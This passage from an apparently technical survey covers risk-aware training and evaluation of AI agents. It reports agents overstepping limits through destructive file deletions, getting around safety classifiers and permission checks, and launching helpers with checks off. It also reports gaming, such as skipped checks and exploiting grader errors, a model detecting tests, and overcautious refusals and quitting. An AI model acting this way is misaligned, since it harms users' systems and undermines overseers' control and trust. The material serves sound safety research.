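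Markowitz and colleagues tested this in six of the most crowded Safety Gym environments. With a fixed penalty for each unsafe event, their main setting led to more total reward and fewer unsafe events than PPO and TRPO in five environments, and a milder setting did so in the sixth. When they combined the weighting with a cap on unsafe events, their agents got more reward in all six environments than agents trained with other capped methods, for the same number of unsafe events. Training took 13 to 16 percent longer. They attribute part of the gain to exploration, because an agent that keeps working on its worst runs is slower to settle into one way of doing the task.

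### Dangers that never appear in the returns

Tail weighting makes bad results count for more, but the agent still has to encounter them in training. In 61 percent of batches of 500 shortcut runs, no run fails. The worst 25 runs then all earn 1.1, so the estimated CVaR is 1.1 and the shortcut still looks better than the safe route. In a sandbox where the harm can't happen, every batch looks like this, and even a very risk-averse agent learns nothing about the danger because it never lowers a return.

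Di Castro and colleagues give an example in which measures of the return are misleading even though the danger is common. A gambler wins or loses $1 on each bet with equal probability, and has to stop on reaching zero. A gambler who starts with $1 has a 75 percent chance of ruin within ten bets, while one who starts with $11 can't be ruined in that time. But the variance of the result is about 4 for the poorer gambler and 10 for the richer one. The richer gambler's average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases is also larger, at about $6.50 compared with $1. Both measures wrongly rank the richer gambler as being at greater risk, because the dollar returns don't include the harm of being ruined. Di Castro and colleagues instead fit a risk function to the simulated probability of ruin.

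The same remedy works for the shortcut, but only if the developer builds the weighting into the penalty itself. If training instead subtracts the expected damage of 0.2 from every shortcut run, all of them score 0.9. That leaves no bad tail, so CVaR is also 0.9 and adds no caution. With the weighting in the penalty, a failure probability of 0.001 counts as 0.02 at the 5 percent level, and the penalty is 0.02 × 200 = 4. The shortcut then scores −2.9 in every batch, even when nothing fails. The risk estimate would also have to be too low by a factor of almost 40, rather than two, before the shortcut looked better.

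A developer can also rank runs by estimated risk instead of by return. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs take the shortcut and none fails. Those 50 have the best returns in the batch, but ranking by estimated risk makes them the worst 5 percent. Ray and colleagues mention a similar constraint, which limits the average total cost over the worst fraction of runs. They object to risk measures based on a single return because such measures don't distinguish doing a task badly from doing it dangerously.

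### When training ignores its successes

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that that confusion can stop an agent from learning the safe route at all. They built a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point for each step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of runs, a guard is present and takes an average of 32 points from the agent. This path has the best average return, but a longer path that avoids the guard has the best CVaR at 5 percent.

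With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to take the long path. Each update used only the worst 20 runs in a batch of 400. At times the agent took the long path in up to half its runs, but none of those runs was ever among the worst 20, so none was used to update it. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. In most updates, the agent had wandered in all of the worst runs without reaching either the guard or the target, and each run scored −32. The size of an update depends on how far the worst runs' scores are from the score at the 5 percent mark, which was also −32, so the agent learned nothing from these updates.

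Larger batches wouldn't have helped. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of an agent's runs share the same lowest score, then at the 5 percent level and with 400 runs per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million, and larger batches reduce it further.

The coding shortcut could cause similar trouble. In a batch of 500 safe runs and 500 shortcuts with no failures, the worst 50 runs are all safe. If the safe runs all score the same, the batch doesn't change the agent. If some are a little slower, CVaR training discourages the slowest ones, which pushes the agent toward the shortcut.

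Greenberg and colleagues' solution, CeSoR, changes two things:

- Training starts by using all the runs and narrows gradually to the worst 5 percent, reaching that level after 80 percent of training. The agent can therefore learn from successful runs early on.
- A sampler makes dangerous conditions more common, such as a guard who is present more often or charges more. It learns which conditions lead to low returns, and training reduces the weight of those runs to correct for their extra frequency.

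The agent learned the long path through the maze only when training used both the sampler and the gradual narrowing. With the sampler alone, it still ignored its successes, and with the narrowing alone, it learned the short path.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1 percent of runs by 28 percent compared with the other methods, and avoided the rare accidents seen with ordinary training. The standard CVaR agent did worse than the ordinary one even on CVaR. In a third test, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent kept eight running at all times, while CeSoR's kept five and added more when demand rose. An agent can therefore avoid the worst outcomes without being equally cautious all the time.

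The sampler supplies the failures that CVaR lacks, but only if the developer can control the conditions that cause them. For the PocketOS agent, that would mean a sandbox in which the staging volume sometimes also serves production. Correcting for the increased frequency of failures also matters. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, warn that training more often on known problem cases can make an agent worse at common ones. CeSoR corrects by weighting, but keeps the weights between one fifth and five for stability. If a developer raised the frequency of a danger from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the correct weight would be 0.002, so a weight of one fifth would be 100 times too large.

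### Estimating the tail from a few bad results

A developer who can't produce more failures might try to learn more from the few that occur. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this, called EVAC. Its critic estimates the whole distribution of future returns for each action, instead of only the average. This approach, called distributional reinforcement learning, lets a program calculate CVaR directly. But the estimates are least reliable in the tail, where data are scarce.

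Extreme value theory, which people also use to study floods and financial losses, offers a way to fill in the tail. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which extreme values exceed a high threshold roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that the excess is at most x is

1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. EVAC treats losses as positive numbers, fits the curve to the worst 4 percent of the critic's estimates, and trains the agent to reduce the average loss in the tail.

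NS and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that incurred a large penalty only some of the time. For example, a running robot had a 5 percent chance of losing 50 points at each step over the speed limit. The researchers counted every such step, including those that drew no penalty. The comparison methods also used CVaR or a distributional critic, but without the fitted tail.

| Test | Risky steps with EVAC | Risky steps with three other methods |
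|---|---|---|
| Running robot (speed) | 2.9% | 17% to 41% |
| Hopping robot (angle) | 3.7% | 11% to 56% |
| Walking robot (angle) | 3.0% | 15% to 20% |
| Safety Gym, one large hazard | 0.0% | 11% to 18% |
| Safety Gym, several small hazards | 2.6% | 13% to 22% |

The penalty probability was 5 percent in the first four tests and 3 percent in the last. EVAC earned about as much as the best of the other methods with the running robot and slightly more in Safety Gym. With the walking robot, it earned 173 points on average, compared with 588 for the highest scorer. When the walking robot crossed the limit, it also went further past it.

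These are large reductions, but a penalty with a 5 percent chance at every step isn't very rare. A robot that speeds for 100 steps can expect about five penalties, so the critic has losses to learn from. Fitting a curve also makes most sense when moderate losses help predict larger ones, as ordinary floods help predict extreme floods. Often no moderate losses come before a deleted database. If 500 shortcut runs all return exactly 1.1, the returns have no tail to fit, and fitting ξ and σ to them can't reveal the loss of 200.

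## Testing whether shortcuts that did not fail are caught

If an agent takes a shortcut in 500 runs and they all end well, a test that scores only results counts 500 successes. To find out whether training has made the agent more careful, developers have to check what it knew when it acted, even in the runs that succeeded. They also need to know how reliably their detector catches each kind of shortcut, because if it misses one kind, the agent will appear never to take it.

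### Finding a check that the agent skipped

In *Near-Miss* (2026), Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research looked for skipped checks in simulated airline customer service. The agents could look up and change reservations under a written policy, which lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. If a customer claims to have booked this morning, an agent might cancel the reservation without looking up the booking time. If the claim is true, the records end up correct and the benchmark counts this as a success.

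The method starts from ToolGuard, an earlier IBM system that uses language models to turn a written policy into short Python programs called guards. Each guard covers one tool that changes records. The guard for cancellations, for example, looks up the booking time and compares it with the clock. ToolGuard normally runs a guard just before a change and blocks the change if it breaks the policy. Rabinovich and colleagues ran the guards after the agent had finished:

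1. Find each change the agent made, and run the matching guard on the same reservation.
2. Note every fact the guard looks up.
3. Search the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that would have supplied the same fact. The customer's word doesn't count.
4. If there is no such lookup and the records still ended up correct, count a near miss.

Like other measures of skipped checks, this count doesn't account for the stakes.

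Six models attempted 50 tasks four times each.

| Model | Runs that changed records | Near misses, as a share of those runs | Open policy violations, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

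GPT-5-chat broke the policy least often but had the most near misses, so a low violation count is poor evidence that an agent checks before it acts. The near-miss rates are shares of all runs that changed records, including runs that failed, so they would be higher as shares of successful runs alone.

The most common shortcut was moving a customer onto a new flight without first confirming that it was available. In other cases, agents charged the payment method from the original booking without checking that the customer's account still listed it.

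### How accurate the detector is

One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand, half from Claude Sonnet 4 and half from Kimi-K2.5, and found near misses in 7 percent. The team then compared four ways of searching a run for an equivalent lookup. Two used a search program that a language model had written in advance, and the other two had a model read each record. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were near misses, and recall is the share of near misses that the detector flagged.

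| Search method | Precision (Claude runs, Kimi runs) | Recall (Claude runs, Kimi runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Program written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the record | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.78, 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reads the record | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 1.00 |

The program from GPT-5.1-Codex often failed to recognize a lookup the agent had made. It flagged 17 and 20 percent of runs, when the true figure was 7 percent. A developer who trained with it would have given about six in ten penalties to agents that had checked.

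The perfect scores may overstate the detector's accuracy. Seven percent of 400 runs is only about 28 near misses, and a detector that overlooks one in ten would still catch all 28 about 5 percent of the time. Rabinovich and colleagues also chose the best of four methods using the same runs on which they measured its accuracy. And if a guard leaves out a rule, the detector won't notice when an agent skips the check that rule requires.

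### Why another count is much higher

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27 to 78 percent of successful runs on airline tasks from the same family of benchmarks and tasks from an online shop. GPT-5 judged each run from its full record. A success counted as clean only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

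| Model | Shop: all successes, clean successes | Airline: all successes, clean successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 60%, 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 48%, 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 40%, 9% |

Most of these violations were not risky shortcuts. An agent that miscalculates a refund while talking to the customer has made a mistake, but it hasn't put the customer's records at risk. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up 35 percent of the errors for GPT-5, 30 percent for Kimi and 24 percent for Mistral. Nearly all the rest were misstatements, such as invented rules or flight details, or promises the agent didn't keep.

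The published percentages imply about 13, 14 and 23 policy-breaking actions in roughly 120, 96 and 80 successful airline runs. If each action came from a separate run, 11, 15 and 29 percent of the successful runs broke a policy. Those shares are much closer to IBM's range, although the two counts still cover different things. For instance, the judge could object when an agent failed to get a customer's confirmation, while Rabinovich and colleagues left confirmations out.

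The judge seems fairly reliable when it reports an error. Cao and colleagues confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen errors by hand, and agreed with the judge on about 94 to 95 percent of the 131 airline successes the judge had marked as corrupt. Both checks covered only errors the judge had reported, so they don't measure how many it missed. The method also treats every violation as equally bad. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which a developer would need to do before training on them.

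*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, law and healthcare. It uses a program instead of a judge to record which facts the agent has established and what each fact is about. Reading the amount of one charge doesn't count as evidence about another, even if the amounts match. The IBM method is less strict about this.

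In tasks that called for a single change, agents acted too early in 37 to 67 percent of the runs in which they acted at all. Some of those actions were also wrong, so the rate of lucky successes was lower. Once the agents had the evidence they needed, nine of the ten combinations of model and agent software took the right action at least 93 percent of the time. The weak point was gathering evidence, which a test of results mostly doesn't measure. Three of the combinations judged at least 95 percent of a set of cases correctly when shown the facts, but completed at most 52 percent of the same cases when they had to find the facts themselves.

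### Blocking forbidden changes does not make agents check

An agent that no longer breaks rules may still be guessing. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports data on this from two systems that supervise an agent while it works. PolicyGuard, the group's earlier system, uses a language model to compare each proposed change with a checklist and block it if something is wrong. PolicyGuide turns the whole policy into a flowchart. Before the agent answers the customer, a model locates each request on the chart and gives the agent the next step.

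Kang and colleagues applied the IBM definition to successful runs that required a change. They counted individual changes rather than runs, so their rates aren't comparable with the 8 to 17 percent above.

| Supervision | Airline changes without a required lookup | Shop changes without a required lookup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% |

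PolicyGuard stopped violations, raising the success rate from 86.5 to 100 percent on airline tasks where the agent should have refused to make a change. But the agent did not check more often before making permitted changes. This may be because a supervisor that acts only when the agent proposes a change does little to make the agent look things up beforehand.

Kang and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates, and each system succeeded on a somewhat different set of runs, so the rise from 25.4 to 32.5 percent may well be chance. The data do support the conclusion that violations can disappear while guessing continues. If a developer judged training only by the number of forbidden changes, an agent could pass while still guessing, and the habit would show up later, when a guess was wrong.

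The same audit gave 0.0 percent for all three systems on a third set of tasks, in telephone and internet support. Kang and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the systems followed the policy, because the guards could not express much of what it required, such as confirming a price or doing repairs in a set order. The detector therefore had almost nothing to find. Two of the researchers then wrote out the required steps and their order from the policy. Without supervision, 35 percent of successful support runs followed every step, compared with 24 percent with PolicyGuard and 63 percent with PolicyGuide.

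### Anthropic's tests for destructive actions

A run on a customer-service benchmark can be checked against a written policy, but coding agents often work without one. In one of Anthropic's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the simulated task described earlier, the model was destructive in 0.3 percent of cases and ineffective in another 0.5 percent, a large improvement on earlier Claude models.

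The other test used records of Anthropic staff's sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in which a model had deleted files, forced changes through or stopped running jobs without explicit permission. Anthropic cut each record just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each produce one next action. A language model then judged whether that action was destructive. Because it assessed the action, a deletion that would have done no damage could still count as destructive.

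Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the records, because of a selection effect. Suppose situations of types X and Y are equally common. Model A does something destructive in 40 percent of X situations and 5 percent of Y situations, and model B's rates are the reverse, so the two models are equally destructive overall. If the test uses only sessions in which A was destructive, 89 percent of them will be type X. A will then be destructive in 36 percent of the reruns and B in 9 percent, so A will look four times as destructive.

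A single action is also a short test. A model that ran one harmless command and then deleted the files would have passed.

Anthropic corrected for both problems when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It used sessions from several Mythos and Opus versions and averaged the results across them, which would make A and B equal in the example above. Each model could take up to eight actions, and another model simulated the system's replies from a long description of the original session. The judge saw the commands without the agent's reasoning or commentary, so these couldn't persuade it that a destructive command was harmless.

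Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, but its destructive actions tended to have wider effects, such as on a shared database instead of local code. Both were more destructive than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression but adds that destructive behavior is rare in absolute terms, with only 1 to 2 percent of sessions flagged. So the 0.3 percent from the earlier simulation didn't mean the problem was nearly solved.

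Rerunning old sessions has a bias that averaging can't remove, because every test comes from a session in which a Claude model did something destructive and somebody noticed. The collection therefore leaves out new kinds of shortcuts and any that ended so well that nobody flagged them.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds evidence from monitoring inside the company. In rare cases, the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, counting only what the monitor caught. That figure can't be compared with 1 to 2 percent of sessions, because a session can contain many completions and the behavior is different.

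### Separating the effect of training from everything else

None of these comparisons shows how much risk-based training helps. Anthropic compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides how their training treated risk, and OpenAI's scores for its Codex models have the same limitation. A developer may know the effect from internal experiments, but an improvement in scores from one release to the next isn't enough to determine it.

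Li and Shi came closer. They trained their small open model with and without a penalty, under otherwise equal conditions, and violations fell almost sixfold with the penalty. But the same rules set the penalties and counted the violations, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent had become more careful about anything those rules didn't cover.

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on the same tasks:

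- One copy receives only the outcome reward.
- Another also receives a penalty for estimated risk.
- A third receives penalties of the same sizes, shuffled at random among the runs.

The shuffled copy serves the same purpose as the irrelevant text that Zhao and colleagues substituted for safety predictions. If the copy with real penalties is no safer than the shuffled one, the risk estimates have not improved safety.

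The results should report near misses as a share of successes and as a share of all tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks before training, 16 of them by luck, and 40 afterward, 8 of them by luck. Near misses have fallen from 16% to 8% of all tasks but are still 20% of successes. The agent is attempting or finishing fewer tasks, and is no more careful on the ones it finishes.

### Planting shortcuts that are safe in the test

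To catch lucky guesses, a developer can build situations in which the guess is always right. In the customers_old example, an agent that deletes the unneeded file without searching will pass any test of results, but the developer can see from the log that it didn't search.

The log alone isn't enough, because some agents run a check and ignore the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a recurring failure of agents that have to follow a company handbook. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they made a decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks. Three agents still went ahead in about half of the runs they completed. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so a detector that only looked for the call would have missed the problem.

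It therefore helps to build each situation in three versions that look identical until the agent checks.

| What a search would show | Careful agent | Agent that guesses | Agent that ignores its search | Overcautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program uses the file | Searches, deletes | Deletes | Searches, deletes | Refuses |
| A program uses the file | Searches, keeps it | Deletes | Searches, deletes | Refuses |
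| The search doesn't work | Tries, then asks | Deletes | Tries, then deletes | Refuses |

A test of results can't distinguish the first three agents on the top row alone. The other rows distinguish the careful agent from the rest, and the top row identifies the agent that refuses everything.

The agent must not be able to tell that it is in a test, which is getting harder to arrange. According to Anthropic's June card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos 5 could distinguish real usage from a synthetic copy 84 percent of the time when asked to compare the two. An agent that recognizes a test might behave better or worse than usual. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 noted that it could reasonably skip paying a customer because the customers were only part of the simulation.

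### Keeping some dangers out of training

An agent that has learned to search before deleting files may not have learned to guard against other dangers. To check, a developer can train on some kinds of danger and test on others. If training covers deleted files and overwritten edits, the test could cover leaked passwords, payments and messages to customers. A critic or grader used as a detector needs the same test, because it may do well only on the dangers in its training data.

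Changing the rules is a milder version of this. Panavas and colleagues wrote ten company handbooks and altered one for each of 65 tasks, for example by changing who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid. An agent that acts on a remembered rule will get some tasks wrong. Programs check the final files, mailboxes and calendars for what the handbook required and what it prohibited. In one task, the calendar must end up with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus three interviews. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2 percent of attempts.

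These checks examine only the final state, so catching a lucky guess would also require a detector like IBM's. But a developer could easily reuse the idea of altering the rules by changing which check a task requires and seeing whether the agent looks up the new requirement.

### Reporting misses and false alarms

A single near-miss rate mixes the agent's behavior with the detector's errors:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

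The false-alarm rate is the share of careful runs that the detector flags. Suppose recall is 90 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. If training reduces the true rate of near misses from 10 percent to 1 percent, the measured rate falls from 13.5 percent to about 5.9 percent. A tenfold improvement looks like a little more than a twofold one. If both error rates are known, a developer can recover the true figure:

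true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Training can also change the error rates, because an agent may keep the shortcuts that its grader misses. The measured rate of shortcuts could then fall to zero while the agent kept guessing. Graders can miss a lot, and on HINTBench even the best models missed nearly half of the skipped checks. Testing with a different detector helps, but people should also label a random sample of the trained agent's runs. The sample should include runs that no detector flagged, because reviewing only flagged runs would reveal false alarms but not missed shortcuts.

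Planting a few known shortcuts in the records is an extra check that takes little work. If a detector misses them, its results can't support a claim that there are no shortcuts, as the 0.0 percent result in telephone support showed.

### How many runs a clean result needs

If an agent takes a shortcut with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For 300 runs, this is 5 percent when p is about 0.01. Zero cases in 300 runs therefore still allows a true rate of about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A handy approximation is

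highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs.

If the detector finds only half of the shortcuts, the upper limit on the shortcut rate doubles, so 300 runs with no detections are consistent with a rate of up to about 2 percent.

The formula assumes independent runs. Benchmarks often repeat each task, and an agent that handles a task carefully once will probably do so again. If 300 runs consist of 75 tasks attempted four times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the test contains only 75 independent observations and the limit is 4 percent. Adding tasks is usually more informative than repeating them.

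Looking for skipped checks takes far fewer runs than waiting for damage. Suppose an agent skips a check in 10 percent of runs, and one skipped check in 1,000 leads to damage. About 30 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one skipped check, while about 30,000 give the same chance of seeing any damage. Comparing two agents takes more runs than finding one skipped check. A developer needs about 430 independent runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the rate of skipped checks from 10 percent to 5 percent, and about 2,300 of each to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent.

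## What risk-based training costs

An agent can lower any measure of risk by doing less work. So a developer who has reduced the rate of shortcuts still has to find out how much useful work the agent stopped doing, and what the labels, computing and rules cost.

### Lost performance

The worst results come from SafeLife, the grid game in which Turner and others tested a penalty for side effects. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of penalty weights on three tasks. When the task was to remove patterns of cells, no weight gave both good performance and few side effects. Weights below about 0.35 made little difference to performance or safety. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to near zero only once the agents had stopped doing the task.

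The other two tasks went wrong differently. When agents had to create patterns, they could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. The overall score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps ÷ 1,000) − 200 × side effects.

Every trained agent scored below 0, the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. In the navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat. But no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and around the fragile ones, and a higher penalty can't help an agent that hasn't learned to tell them apart.

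Newer methods don't always show such an abrupt trade-off. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also tries a range of weights, using them to choose among several answers from a language model. Average harm exceeds the limit until the weight reaches a certain value, and raising the weight further makes the answers less helpful than they need to be, so that value is the best choice. However, this method only selects among finished answers, so a high weight can't stop the model from learning its task. In Li, Wu and Shi's simulation, which did involve training, a small weight cut harm substantially with almost no loss of reward.

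Li and Shi's agents also became safer without giving up, though on the most realistic test they rarely succeeded with or without the penalty. It probably helped that the careful alternative earned a credit and that the penalty applied to specific commands, whereas many ordinary moves in SafeLife can disturb something. A small penalty can even make an agent more active. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent trained with a penalty weight of one fortieth of the reward for success covered more of its environment than an agent trained without a penalty.

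The form of the reward also affects how useful the agent is. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a model to filter out dangerous tools before an agent can use them. When the researchers replaced the model's graded reward with an all-or-nothing one, the agent became less useful but no safer. The score on harmless requests fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while the score on harmful requests stayed at 0.19.

Fixed weights become harder to choose when there are several limits. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues' *CAPO* (2026) rewrote agents' prompts to meet limits on behavior such as tool use and needless escalation. Using weights that adjusted automatically, it met every limit in all six combinations of task area and model. No method with a fixed weighted score did so in more than one. None of these experiments tested a range of penalties while training a highly capable agent on long tasks, so it is still unclear how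 abrupt the trade-off would be in that setting.

### Needless refusals and questions

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Agents can also lose abilities that the training examples didn't involve. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary responses. None of the examples used tools, yet two of the models stopped calling tools for harmless requests.

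Bonagiri and colleagues got a better result by telling agents when to quit. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with permission to quit noticed the problem but sent the money to the first address anyway. An agent with explicit instructions to quit when it could not rule out harm stopped and asked which address to use. On average, the explicit instructions raised the safety score by 0.40, compared with 0.17 for permission alone. The table shows the effect of the explicit instructions on four of the models, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 3.

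| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.85 | 8% |

Average helpfulness barely fell, but it started at about 1.0, which on this scale means a small chance of completing the task, so it had little room to fall. All the tasks were risky, so the study also couldn't show how often agents quit needlessly. GPT-5 ended up nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting a sixth as often, so an agent can reach that level of safety without quitting as often as Claude 4 Sonnet did.

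These agents followed a prompt and received no training. A developer training the same behavior can lower the reward for needless caution. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), an agent can earn up to 1.0 for completing a task, but at most 0.3 for partial progress if it hands a solvable task back too early. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe answer to a sensitive but acceptable request a reward 1.0 higher than it gives a refusal. Tests should also count needless caution, as Anthropic does by counting ineffective runs.

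### When accurate warnings make an agent worse

Interrupting an agent can ruin a run that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with the small critic described earlier, which warns an agent or undoes its last action. The paper found that a critic can predict failures accurately without preventing them effectively. Given a step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failed run's step as riskier about 94 percent of the time.

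Suppose a share p of runs fail without intervention. If intervention rescues a share r of those and ruins a share d of the successful runs, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervention therefore helps only when p exceeds d ÷ (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. The agent's failure rate, p, was 89 percent, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 points. In the full test, the largest significant gain was 2.8 points.

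On question-answering tasks, where agents usually succeeded, no form of intervention improved any model's average success rate. The best version left GLM-4.7 unchanged at 70.3 percent and cut MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0 to 38.5 percent. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. When the system undid a correct answer, the agent often dropped it and started an unnecessary search. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57 percent of the time without interruptions, 51 percent when the critic interrupted it, and 49 percent when it was interrupted equally often at random. Even perfect prediction would have raised success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

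Vasudev and colleagues counted failed tasks and treated them all as equally bad. But preventing the deletion of a production database may justify warnings that ruin many routine runs. A training penalty, unlike a warning, can't disrupt the run because it comes after the action.

A predictor can also look accurate because it recognizes hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and gives each task its known failure rate ranks 90 percent of failure-success pairs correctly, but it can only guess which runs of the same task will fail. Early in a run, real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, where 0.50 is chance. Stopping runs early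 was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that reading a coding agent's run added no measurable predictive value beyond the task's difficulty and the model attempting it. A predictor based mainly on those two factors would, like SafetyDrift's estimates, provide little signal for group-relative training. With other training methods, it might teach the agent to avoid hard tasks.

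### One penalty in three

A grader that rarely makes mistakes can still penalize a lot of sound conduct. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 runs contain a risky shortcut, and a grader catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound runs. It penalizes 90 risky runs and 45 sound ones, so a third of its penalties fall on sound runs. That share grows as shortcuts become rarer.

| Runs with a shortcut | Risky runs penalized, per 1,000 | Sound runs penalized, per 1,000 | Share of penalties on sound runs |
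|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |

This doesn't necessarily teach the agent the wrong lesson. If the grader's errors are random, a shortcut receives 0.90 of the penalty on average and sound conduct receives 0.05. The difference is 0.85 however rare shortcuts are, so training still favors sound conduct. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of group-relative training to show that this difference determines the direction of learning. When the difference is positive, random errors mostly slow learning down. When it is zero, the agent learns nothing, and when it is negative, the agent learns the opposite of what the developer intended. The paper's experiments with programming tasks showed the same reversal at zero.

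The effect of reward errors on real training is hard to predict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when trained without errors. Another model collapsed when the rewards were wrong for 30 percent of questions.

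Random false alarms also make refusing more attractive. If a completed task earns 1 and a flagged run loses P, careful work earns 1 − 0.05P on average. Refusing earns 0, so the agent does better by refusing once P is above 20. This is the inaction trap again, even though the agent still receives an outcome reward.

Consistent errors can be worse than random ones. Suppose a grader flags every deletion that follows a thorough search, because it detects the deletion but misses the search, and flags 90 percent of careless deletions. If careful deletions make up 5 percent of sound runs and the grader flags no other sound run, its false-alarm rate is only 5 percent. But it penalizes careful deletions more often than careless ones, so training teaches the agent to stop searching.

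Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether an agent can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer with a certain keyword, and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that consistent errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the kind of error. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) finds that agents learned to choose tools from superficial cues in the prompt, mostly when the cue matched the task more than about 80 percent of the time. If false alarms are closely correlated with a word such as "delete", an agent might similarly learn to avoid the tools usually used when that word appears.

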